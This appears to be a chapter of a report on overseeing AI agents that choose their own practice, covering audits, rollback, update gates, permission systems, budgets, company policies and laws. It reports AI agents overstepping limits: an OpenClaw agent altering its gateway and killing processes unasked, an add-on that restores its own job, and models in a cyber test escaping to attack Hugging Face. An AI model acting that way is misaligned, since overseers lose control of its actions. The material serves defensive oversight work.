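Changes to files are the easiest to trace. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) shows how to trace them in OpenClaw. The investigators began with a clean virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire state they could save. They then carried out one action at a time, such as sending the agent a message or adding a calendar event, and after each one compared the machine with its previous state to see which files the agent had created, changed or deleted. Overseers could do the same after each round of learning to find which round had produced a bad note. They would still need a test to find out whether the note had affected the agent's behaviour.

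Regular comparisons also help overseers notice changes sooner. *ClawKeeper* (2026) describes protections for OpenClaw that include a daily scan for unauthorised folder changes and settings that no longer match an approved baseline. If SOUL.md had been part of such a baseline, a daily scan could have revealed the nightly edits within a day instead of two weeks. But the agent runs this scan itself. Overseers should keep the baseline on a separate system and run the comparison there, because an audit is worth little if it relies on the honesty and competence of the agent under review. *ClawKeeper* illustrates the scan with a case study but does not measure how often it would catch a harmful change.

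Auditors have to review the whole sequence of steps as well as each step. In a case from *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), an agent took a user's broad request as permission to defend a computer. It found suspicious network traffic and tried to block two internet addresses, but the blocking tool was not installed. It then changed the settings of the gateway, the program through which it operates, shut down a running process and tried to restart it by hand. The user had authorised none of this, though each step was a reasonable response to the one before. An inspector who checked the steps one at a time could have approved them all. Learning can drift in the same way. A note about being flexible with loyal customers looks harmless, and so does a later note that counts anyone with two orders as loyal, but together they remove the 30-day limit for many customers.

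When a skill is stored in weights, auditors have no file to compare line by line, but they can use saved checkpoints to narrow down when the agent learned it. If the shop saves a copy every day, auditors can test the one from the middle of the month, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and repeat until they find the day. For 30 days, five tests are enough. At 140 attempts per test, that takes 700 attempts, compared with 4,200 for testing every copy. The method works only if the agent keeps the skill once it has learned it. If the agent keeps forgetting and relearning, like one of Kanitscheider and colleagues' Minecraft agents, auditors could end up searching the wrong half.

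Once auditors find the day, they can list the tasks the agent practised that day as possible causes. To prove that one of them was responsible, they would have to repeat the training without it. Sheth and colleagues argue that such comparisons are especially hard for open-ended systems, because small early differences can grow into large ones. The auditors would need several runs with the suspected task and several without it to separate its effect from chance. One full run of the Little-Zoo agent took 80 hours on an Nvidia H100 AI chip. Ten runs with the task and ten without would take 1,600 hours, even though the model has only 248 million parameters. For large agents, auditors will often have to settle for a probable cause.

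### Does undoing a change work?

Deleting the source of a problem may leave behind the skills an agent built from it. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that managers always accept late returns, and the agent saves this as a note. A week later it writes a refund skill that relies on the note and shares the skill with an agent at another branch. If auditors delete only the note, both agents will still grant late refunds. Neither copy of the skill mentions the customer's claim, so a search for its wording would not find them. To find and fix such skills, auditors need a record of which notes the agent used when it wrote each one.

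*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, published in October 2026, reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on this kind of repair and equally few studies of what happens after an agent resumes learning. Most of the work concerns earlier stages, such as deciding what an agent may save, controlling when it uses saved material and containing harm where it appears. The survey suggests that the gap exists because one success is enough to show that an attack works, while a recovery has to hold everywhere the harmful influence could return.

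The survey also warns that blocking an event does not repair its cause. If a filter stops the shop's agent from issuing a late refund, the agent will pass a test that counts improper refunds. But the bad note is still there, and the agent may act on it again in a case the filter does not cover.

Sometimes the cause can restore itself. At the start of each session, the ClawHub add-on checks whether its nightly job still exists and recreates it if it is missing. An auditor who deleted the job and immediately retested the agent would think the problem was solved, but the job would be back in the next session. A retest should therefore include at least one session restart.

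Restoring an old checkpoint reliably removes what the weights have learned since, but the agent may well choose the same practice again because its goal space and selection rule are unchanged. If it follows absolute learning progress, it may practise the removed skill more than before, because the drop in performance looks like forgetting. The auditors would therefore have to restore the progress record along with the weights, and remove any notes or skill files the agent had saved since the checkpoint.

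How long auditors should wait before the final test depends on how long the change took to develop. If the address-finding skill took 12 days to appear, a clean result the next morning is weak evidence that it won't come back. The auditors could let the repaired agent learn for at least another 12 days and run an unrepaired copy alongside it in a simulated shop. If the skill develops only in the unrepaired copy, the repair has probably worked. If it develops in neither, the original change may have been partly due to chance, and the auditors will have learned little about the repair.

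Mao and colleagues kept only an agent's skill library in their experiment. Auditors could also do the reverse, deleting the suspected skill and keeping the rest. If the harm continued, that would show the agent had stored the lesson somewhere else as well.

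## What limits can overseers set on what an agent learns?

Overseers can restrict the tasks an agent may propose, decide what gets scored, guide the agent with human examples, check each change before the agent keeps it, control what its skills can access, and cap how much it learns between reviews. Limits on what the agent practises are imperfect, because practising a permitted task can also improve a forbidden skill. Limits on access are more reliable, but they only restrict what the agent can do with a skill it already has. Researchers have measured how some of these limits affect performance and how well others enforce permissions, but there is little direct evidence that any of them stops an agent from getting better at a dangerous skill.

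### Restricting the goal space

Overseers can write a list of allowed task classes, and the system discards any proposed task outside them. They can instead write a list of forbidden classes and let everything else through. The allowed list is safer for an agent that invents its own tasks, because nobody can foresee every dangerous task. If the shop's customer-service agent may practise only refunds, deliveries, disputes and order look-ups, it needs someone's approval before it starts on fraud checks.

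A ban on certain tasks is easy to enforce when the agent picks from a fixed menu. When the agent writes its own tasks, a classifier has to check each proposal, and it will make mistakes. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 tasks, 2% of them forbidden, and the classifier catches 95% of those. Ten forbidden tasks get through. Ten tasks may teach the agent very little, but if they earn a high learnability reward, training will make the agent more likely to propose similar tasks in the form the classifier missed. Penalising blocked proposals could push the agent away from the forbidden subject, or merely towards wording that passes. Overseers should therefore keep the blocked proposals and read some of them, since a growing number of near misses is an early warning.

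Even a perfect classifier restricts only which tasks an agent practices, and practice on permitted tasks can also improve forbidden skills. Absolute Zero's programming puzzles, for example, improved its mathematics. Overseers therefore still have to test the forbidden skills most closely related to what the agent is allowed to practice.

How much a boundary reduces an agent's performance depends on how tight it is. The tightest possible goal space is the original task list, and SENTINEL's banking agent scored five percentage points higher than an agent confined to one. A boundary around a whole line of work reduces performance much less, because SENTINEL achieved that gain while staying within customer service.

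### Withholding the score

Reinforcement learning depends on scores, so an agent should improve little at unscored tasks. Overseers can therefore limit what an agent learns by withholding the verifier or the practice environment. A coding agent with no program to attack and no tool that detects a successful break-in can write many attacks without finding out which ones work. This argument rests mainly on how the training works, since the experiments described so far were designed to supply good scores rather than withhold them.

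The limit fails if the agent can produce its own scores. R-Zero, the self-play system from 2025, scores its answers by majority vote, which can reward practice in any subject where the model can write an answer. A coding agent can also write its own tests. Overseers who rely on this limit therefore have to control who can add verifiers and review new verifiers as carefully as new tasks.

Overseers can also add a score for behaviour they want to keep. In the earlier example, training made the shop's agent less likely to check a customer's identity, because only half of the attempts with the check succeeded. If an attempt instead earns 1 only when the order is correct and the agent made the check, the average reward is 0.5 with the check and 0 without it, so training makes the check more likely. But someone has to specify each such behaviour in a form that a program can score, which is much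 harder for good judgement than for an identity check.

### Anchoring practice to human examples

People can also steer an agent by example. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added a small set of human questions to R-Zero and called the result R-Few. It works like this:

1. Show examples. The proposer sees between zero and five questions drawn at random from the human set.
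2. Write a question. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2 × |*s* − 0.5|, where *s* is the solver's success rate, minus a penalty for repetition. It is highest when the solver is right half the time.
3. Sort by difficulty. The solver tries each question, human or generated, several times, and the system keeps those of middling difficulty.
4. Train on the mixture. The human questions count for more, so that the far more numerous generated ones do not drown them out.

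The human set was 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions gathered from the web, so it held roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions. The table gives average scores across nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

| Training | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human questions | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
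| R-Few, 5% of the human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger R-Few model used 5% of the human questions and slightly outscored a model trained on all of them. Human questions may not be essential for scores like these, though. SPICE, which generates its tasks from a large collection of documents, scored 51.4 and 55.4, although those figures come from a separate report.

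For an overseer, the stability of training matters more than the scores. A measure of the variety of R-Zero's questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose again only because the questions had become extremely long. R-Few's questions stayed steady in length and variety throughout.

Yu and colleagues also tried drawing the human questions from a single subject. The model usually improved most in that subject, so they conclude that developers can steer an agent's growth by choosing the data. But mathematics questions helped in many subjects, and there were strong links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics. Overseers therefore can't rely on the choice of data to strictly limit learning to one subject.

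Anchoring influences what the agent learns but does not block anything. If R-Few picks each number of examples equally often, one prompt in six contains no human question. The paper also describes a bonus for questions that resemble the human ones, but its reward formula omits this bonus, so the examples in the prompt may be the proposer's only guide. The tests cover only mathematics and reasoning, so they do not show whether anchoring would preserve refusals or slow the learning of a dangerous skill. Researchers could test the effect on refusals by adding examples of good refusals to the human set.

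Anchoring takes little effort, since people can assemble a few thousand questions once and reuse them. A stricter version would freeze the proposer so that it could not learn to write odd tasks, but when Yu and colleagues left R-Few's proposer untrained, the larger model lost 3.0 points in mathematics and 1.5 in general reasoning.

### Usefulness is not permission

An update gate is a check that a learned change must pass before the agent may keep it. It acts after practice, so it can catch harmful results of practice that looked harmless. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, the survey from October 2026, models the gate with two separate quantities. For each candidate change δ, *u*(δ) estimates how useful it is, and *c*(δ) stands for the evidence of safety and authorization that the system requires. In simplified form, the rule is:

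keep δ only if *u*(δ) is high enough and *c*(δ) is satisfied

The system can also revise a candidate, quarantine it or keep none of them.

The survey's main point about this model is that "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion", where promotion means giving a lesson a more lasting, more general or more powerful role. Suppose a supervisor lets the shop's agent grant one late refund to a customer who was in hospital, and the customer is delighted. The agent could save a record of the case, or it could save a rule that customers who have been ill get late refunds. The good result is a reason to keep the record, but the agent still has no permission to save the rule, because the supervisor approved only one exception.

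According to the survey, a promotion is safe only under four conditions:

- Someone or something with the authority to do so has approved the new role.
- The safety conditions that held in the original case still hold where the agent will use the lesson.
- The system has kept any evidence against the lesson.
- Overseers can still trace the lesson back to its source.

The survey also separates permission to store something from permission to act on it. For instance, the shop's agent might save any claim a customer makes about the returns policy but never treat it as an instruction. This makes the gate less burdensome, because the strictest check is needed only when a stored item is about to influence a decision.

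When the change is in the weights, overseers have no rule to read, so *c* has to rest on tests of behaviour. The baseline for those tests matters a great deal. Suppose the gate accepts any update that lowers the agent's refusal rate by no more than one percentage point. If it compares each version with the previous one, 20 updates could all pass and together lower the rate by 20 points. Comparing each version with the one people originally approved limits the total drop to one point, apart from errors in the tests.

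A gate checks only what its designers put into it. As the survey notes, a change that satisfies *c* complies with the controls in place at that moment, which may omit some of what users or the company need. The gate can also loosen if its standards change. In one system the survey cites, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluator evolves with the agent. Overseers should keep the tests and thresholds where the agent's learning cannot alter them. The survey offers the gate as a way of analysing systems and does not measure how well one would work.

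### Checking new skills and their combinations

Skill libraries already screen skills, but mostly for usefulness. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 systems for creating skills by what each verifies before saving a skill. Voyager tests the code, AutoSkill asks a language model to judge, and Skill0 checks nothing. These checks can greatly affect performance. Li reports that the pass rate of a system called CoEvoSkills fell from 71.1% to 41.1% when its designers removed its verifier. Another system, PSN, accepts changes provisionally and reverses them if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. This rule would not detect that a change had made the agent stop refusing something it used to refuse, unless one of the three tasks called for that refusal.

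A test that checks only whether a skill works will pass harmful skills that work. HarmfulSkillBench, which Li cites, found 4,858 harmful skills among the 98,440 it collected, or about one in 20. Many such skills are not malware, so finding them requires a policy on what an agent may do as well as a search for malicious code.

Security scanners help, but their error rate is substantial. In one study that Li describes, 26.1% of 31,132 public skills had at least one weakness. The scanner caught 82.5% of the flawed skills, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged were flawed. At these rates, a batch of 1,000 skills would include about 261 flawed ones. The scanner would catch 215 of them, miss 46, and wrongly flag 33 sound skills.

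Some harm appears only when an agent combines two skills. Suppose the shop's agent has one skill that reads a customer's order to answer questions about it, and another that posts answers on the shop's public help page. Each is harmless alone, but an agent that uses one after the other could publish a customer's home address. Li points out that scanners examine skills individually, not in sequence, and that even the systems closest to checking combinations do not fully solve the problem.

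A common permission rule can't solve it either. Badhe and colleagues state the rule as a condition on *T*ₛ, the set of tools that skill *s* uses:

*T*ₛ ⊆ *T*(permitted)

The agent may activate a skill only if every tool the skill uses is permitted in the current situation. But this rule never blocks a combination of permitted skills, because if two skills each use only permitted tools, so do the two together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A library of 100 skills has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a 101st skill would add 100 more pairs. Checking what the agent does with the skills, when data leaves the system or an action takes effect, is more practical.

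### Gaining skills without gaining access

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes software that enforces such checks. It sits between an agent and the computer's files, networks and tools. Its principle is that an agent may change what it can ask for, but cannot thereby change what it is allowed to affect. An action goes ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

- The process that requests it is still running.
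- That process has permission for the specific resource, such as one folder.
- The action lies within the ceiling that people set for the current task.
- A fixed policy or a person approves it.
- Enough of the budget remains.
- The action uses one of the system's defined operations.

Each condition must be met separately, so a person's approval does not make up for a missing permission. Learning or installing a skill lets the agent make new requests but does not change its permissions. If the agent starts a helper process, it can pass on only permissions it already has. Overseers can undo a change by restoring an old checkpoint without also restoring permissions that people have since withdrawn.

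In a separate check, the system labels information by how sensitive it is, and the labels stay attached as the agent copies or summarises it. In the help-page example, the customer's address would still be labelled private when the second skill tried to post it. The system would block the post because the public page would not be cleared for private data, even if nobody had tested those two skills together.

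Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks, some of which included attempts to gain access through new skills, self-written tools or helper processes. The full system carried out all 119 permitted actions and no unauthorized ones. With a plain wrapper around the tools, 20 of the 29 actions carried out were unauthorized. With a wrapper that asked for confirmation, 20 of 64 were. Because the plans were scripted, the tests show how well the software enforces its rules, but little about how a determined model would probe them. The system also met every safety check in 12 further runs with a real language model.

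This protects against an agent whose abilities outgrow its job, but not against misuse of permissions the agent needs. If the shop's agent may issue refunds, for example, it can still issue foolish ones. Zhang lists further gaps. Agent libOS is not a sandbox at the operating-system level, so if people let the agent run a general command line, a program it starts there can act with all the rights of the user's account. The system also can't control what happens to data once a trusted recipient has it, or reverse an outside effect such as a sent email.

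The agent also keeps the skill. If someone copies its weights to a computer with looser permissions, the copy can use whatever the agent has learned.

### Budgets and pauses

A budget caps how much an agent can do before someone reviews it. It may limit training steps, practice attempts, computing time or saved skills. Agent libOS shows how to make a budget hard to evade while an agent is working. Before an action, the system can reserve the most that the action could use. It then counts the actual use against the budgets of the process and every process above it, so an agent cannot get a larger budget by starting helpers. A training system could count practice in the same way.

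How often overseers should review an agent's learning depends on how quickly it can go wrong. A review of R-Zero every 100 steps would have come after its questions had lost their variety, and its recovering score could have hidden the problem. A reviewer who read 20 of the questions would have noticed the lack of variety immediately.

R-Few's schedule has a natural place for such a review. The proposer trains for five steps, the solver trains for ten, and then the proposer supplies a fresh set of questions. Overseers could pause training there and read a sample of the questions before the solver trains on them.

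The progress triggers described earlier can also pause the learning, but only if overseers choose the right measurement. In R-Few, the solver's success rate drops sharply whenever new questions arrive and recovers as it learns to answer them. An alarm based on that rate could go off in every cycle, even if nothing unusual had happened. Success on a fixed set of test tasks that the agent never practises is a better trigger. A separate program should run the tests and pause the learning, so that the pause doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

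Overseers can pause an agent's learning without interrupting its work. The shop can keep using the last approved version, with its weights and notes frozen, while people study the new one, though this slows the agent's learning.

Budgets restrict harmless and dangerous practice equally. Even a small budget may be enough to bring back a removed skill, since removed skills returned within several hundred steps in earlier experiments. Stops triggered by progress are still mostly an idea. Zhang tested budgets only as one condition among several, and R-Few followed a fixed schedule.

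### A coding agent that wants to find flaws

Suppose a software company has an agent that maintains its products. The agent often fails when a repair involves a security flaw, so it proposes to practice by searching popular open-source programs for flaws and writing an exploit to prove that each one is real. The proposal is sensible, since the agent can't repair flaws it can't find, but it would also train the agent to break into software.

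| Limit | Effect on the proposal | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Goal space | Narrows it to finding and repairing flaws in copies of the company's own code | Whether the agent needs this skill at all |
| Verifier | Narrows it further by scoring repairs and not break-ins | What counts as proof of a flaw |
| Human examples | Steer practice towards careful reporting and repair | Which examples to include |
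| Update gate | Blocks the result if exploit skills pass an agreed level | The level, and what to do when the agent exceeds it |
| Authority | Permits practice in an isolated copy and blocks access to live systems | Any exception |
| Budget | Permits a short trial, then stops | Whether to continue |

The security team must first decide whether better repairs are worth the added risk. This is their most important decision, because no formula can settle it. They might, for example, let the agent practise only on old copies of the company's programs in which engineers have planted flaws.

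The verifier gives a reward of 1 if the agent's repair stops a known input from crashing the program and all the ordinary tests still pass. It gives no reward for taking control of the computer or for steps towards doing so. The team also writes 200 examples in which an engineer finds a flaw, reports it privately and repairs it. These measures don't completely separate repair skills from attack skills, because both start from the same understanding of the flaw.

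The practice therefore takes place on a machine without network access, passwords or customer data. Isolation can fail, especially for an agent that is learning to find flaws. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test hacked the infrastructure around the test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, one step in the attack was reaching the internet through a service that the models could use to download software packages. The survey does not treat this as a failure of self-directed learning. The team should still copy any packages the coding agent needs onto the machine beforehand, because even a narrow connection might give the agent wider access.

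The team allows 50 training steps and then tests a frozen copy on new programs. Suppose the share of flaws that the agent repairs has risen from 40% to 55%, and the share for which it can build a working exploit has risen from 2% to 9%, above the 5% limit the team had agreed on beforehand. The update easily passes the usefulness test but fails the authorization test, so the gate quarantines it.

A person now has to decide again. The team could discard the update and keep the old agent. It could change the practice, perhaps by telling the agent where each flaw is so that it trains only on repairs. Or it could accept the update but use the agent only on the isolated machine, with an engineer transferring each repair to the live product. The last option keeps the 15-point gain but relies heavily on the isolation, which is a reason to have someone other than the agent's developers approve it.

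The agent's new ability doesn't give it permission to scan the company's live servers. If it later asks to do so, a system like Agent libOS would refuse the request until a person with the proper authority granted permission. The task's permission ceiling should rule out scanning another company's servers, so that a hurried approval can't allow it.

### When people become the bottleneck

Tight limits make self-chosen practice less useful. The coding agent might have learned more from thousands of open-source programs than from the company's own code, or found a better exercise than any the security team thought of. The measured gains from self-chosen tasks are moderate, often a few percentage points, so a company could easily spend more on reviewing the practice than the practice is worth. Strict limits make the most sense where a mistake would be serious, as with software flaws, and are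 harder to justify for practice at adding up refunds.

Human review is the scarcest resource for overseers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that skills written by experts are precise but slow to produce and maintain, so they often serve as a starting set for automated methods. Reviewing skills is also slow. Li argues that systems for tracking changes should be able to handle 100 to 1,000 edits a day. If each edit took five minutes to review, this would take between 8 and 83 hours a day, or up to about ten people working full time.

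Automated screening can reduce how much people have to review. Li cites SkillSieve, a tool that filters 86% of skills without any paid calls to a language model. If people had to read only the remaining 140 of 1,000 skills, they would need about 12 hours instead of 83. But screening tools' judgments often differ from those of experts. When a different tool judged whether 75 medical research skills were ready for release, its agreement with experts was only 0.449 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

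A better way to save time may be to review lessons only when they are promoted, which the survey distinguishes from storing them. The agent could save notes on individual cases freely, and a person would review a note only before it became a standing rule, a shared skill or part of the weights. If 20 of 1,000 notes reached that point in a day, reviewing them would take less than two hours. This works only if the system reliably detects promotions, including gradual ones in which the agent consults the same note in more and more cases.

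In Agent libOS, a person who receives a request can choose to always allow it, always deny it or be asked each time. A standing approval saves time, but it is risky for an agent that keeps learning, because the person approved an earlier version with fewer abilities. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes a proposal to specify in advance which changes to an agent leave a permission in force. For example, an agent might keep its permission to read a company's source code after learning to format text, but lose it after learning to build exploits. People would then have to renew approvals most often for the agents that learned fastest.

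## What do company policies and laws require?

Company policies and AI laws mostly set rules about what a model can do, how much it speeds up AI research and what harm it causes. None of the main ones requires a new test just because an agent chooses its own practice tasks. The European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have rules for products that keep learning after sale, but those rules depend on the maker listing the changes in advance, which is hard when an agent invents its own tasks.

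### Company thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy listing abilities that call for stronger protection, and all three lists include speeding up or automating AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for this ability. A model reaches High if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

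The table gives the thresholds in dated versions of the three policies. Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more chips.

| Policy | Research thresholds | What leads to a new test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | An engineer's help for every researcher; then five times the 2024 pace, or a superhuman research agent | A new frontier model; an agent, even an internal one, that substantially advances the frontier; a major change such as allowing fine-tuning; an update with unexpectedly large gains |
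| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's job; then two years of progress in one | Four times the effective computing power, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | AI progress well above historical rates; then full automation of any Google team working on AI | Regular tests, with alert levels meant to go off before the model reaches the threshold |

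Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies more on risk reports, which the company committed to publishing every three to six months.

These thresholds measure the effect on AI research, so they fit self-directed learning poorly. The shop's customer-service agent could choose all its own practice tasks without approaching a threshold, because it does no AI research. A model that doubled the pace of AI research could cross one even if people had picked all its training tasks.

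Self-directed learning could still trigger a test indirectly, by making an agent much more capable. OpenAI's rule on unexpected gains would then apply, but only once someone noticed the gain. OpenAI's framework also says that a model fine-tuned from one below the High level will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. An agent that learns through many small updates could pass each time, even if they added up to a large gain. Anthropic's older rule was better in this respect because it required a full assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning, whether or not anyone had noticed a change. However, an agent's skills can grow in weeks, well before that assessment would be due.

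*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a call by international scientists for a broader limit, a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval. Read literally, the red line would cover the shop's agent whenever it saved new weights overnight. It would also cover much harmless learning, so a workable version would have to specify whether a person can approve a whole class of updates at once.

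### What OpenAI did near a Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The closest test of this rule so far involved hacking rather than self-improvement. On August 7, 2026, soon after its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

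OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place. The episode shows that a company can pause frontier training, but OpenAI decided when to stop and what conditions it had to meet before restarting.

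The new monitoring rules come closer to covering self-directed learning than the thresholds do. Before the incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

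OpenAI would be monitoring an agent that used tools to practise hacking on its own initiative. But the monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. An agent could get better at a dangerous skill inside its sandbox without doing any of these things.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would be a natural place to state who chooses the practice tasks and within what limits. For now, OpenAI calls full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration.

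*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never explains how a "superhuman" research scientist, its threshold for self-improvement, differs from current models, which are superhuman at narrow tasks. It also points out that outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5 for biology, hacking and deliberate underperformance, but nobody outside OpenAI had tested it for self-improvement. The second objection is more serious because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on each release, overseen by a board committee.

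Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a passage from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, which is the lower threshold. It is the first model the company has released with that rating. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating in this category requires only tighter security. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting the rating and for adding monitoring and alignment checks, but doubts that these would be enough when it mattered most.

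### Planning for change in advance

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. This is called a conformity assessment, and a substantial modification requires a new one. Under Article 43, however, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

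Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs to its later operation. For example, a hiring system might learn from the careers of the people it recommended. It would have no data on how the people it rejected would have done, so an early bias against some group could confirm itself. An agent that picks its own practice creates a similar loop, since what it has learned influences what it studies next, but the provision is about biased outputs, not which skills an agent acquires.

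Neither provision would normally apply to the shop's agent, because handling refunds is not a high-risk use. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by more than a year.

The FDA has worked out the idea of advance planning in more detail. Makers of medical devices often need the agency's authorisation before changing a product, which is slow for software that improves with each new batch of data. Congress therefore allowed predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The maker submits the plan along with the device, and the agency reviews both together. Take software that marks possible bleeding on brain scans. Its plan would have three parts:

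1. Description of modifications. The company intends to retrain the software on images from two newer types of scanner. Its purpose and the patients it is meant for stay the same.
2. Modification protocol. The company states where the new images will come from, how it will retrain the software and how it will test the result. It might promise that every new version will find at least 92% of bleeds in 2,000 images that it never uses for training. The protocol also covers how hospitals will receive and hear about the update.
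3. Impact assessment. The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make these changes without a new application. A version that finds only 90% of bleeds fails the company's own test, so the company cannot release it under the plan. Extending the software to children would need a new submission, because the plan does not mention them. The plan works as an update gate whose tests the regulator has approved in advance.

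This works because the device does only one thing. Doctors can establish whether each scan shows a bleed, the same 2,000 images can test every version, and retraining on brain scans will not teach the software unrelated skills. A general agent has none of these advantages. Many of the tasks that SENTINEL's banking agent practised did not exist when training began, so no plan written beforehand could have listed them. Testing only the intended changes would also miss any transfer to other skills.

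A plan could still suit a narrow agent if it set boundaries instead of listing every task. The shop could commit to limiting the agent's practice to refunds, deliveries and disputes, running a fixed set of tests for refusals and dangerous skills, and restoring the old version after any failure. Whoever approved the plan would rely heavily on the choice of tests. For a general agent, the list of skills to test has no obvious end.

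### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, so self-directed practice would too. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months. The rules on internal use matter for self-directed learning because much of it may happen before a model is released.

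Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an agent taught itself to build exploits but did not harm or deceive anyone, its developer would probably not have to report it.

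OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, describes how the company meets the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers publicly released models, but covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they circumvent oversight. For models under the EU Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if further training materially changes a model's abilities and undermines the case for accepting its risks. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is needed. It can skip the update if abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is at least as safe as a similar one. These rules apply to continued learning, but they depend on the company detecting the change in abilities.

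New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither New York nor California requires independent audits. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require them annually from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to do so. An annual audit may find that a company has broken its own rules, but it is too infrequent to catch a skill that an agent develops within a month.

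### Assessors inside the companies

Two companies have gone beyond these laws by giving outside assessors access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access similar to that of employees. The company compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

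OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

When an agent chooses what to learn, what assessors can access matters more than how many assessors there are. They need the task log, the rejected changes and the saved checkpoints, but an assessor whose agreed scope covers only the finished model would see none of these. Delays also matter, because a report on an agent that learns every day can be out of date before anyone reads it.

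Redactions can remove the most important evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses a METR report that Anthropic commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors. That is a reasonable concern for a company, but the redaction leaves outsiders unable to check the figure.

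### The dispute over recursive self-improvement

Policy debate in 2026 has focused more on whether AI systems will soon build their own successors than on practice tasks. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company offered few specifics. It cited arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model and said that the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

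Critics such as Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubt the offer. He told Stokel-Walker that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down, and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown anyway. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before. A possible commercial motive is a reason to want evidence from outside the company, though it would not make the warning false.

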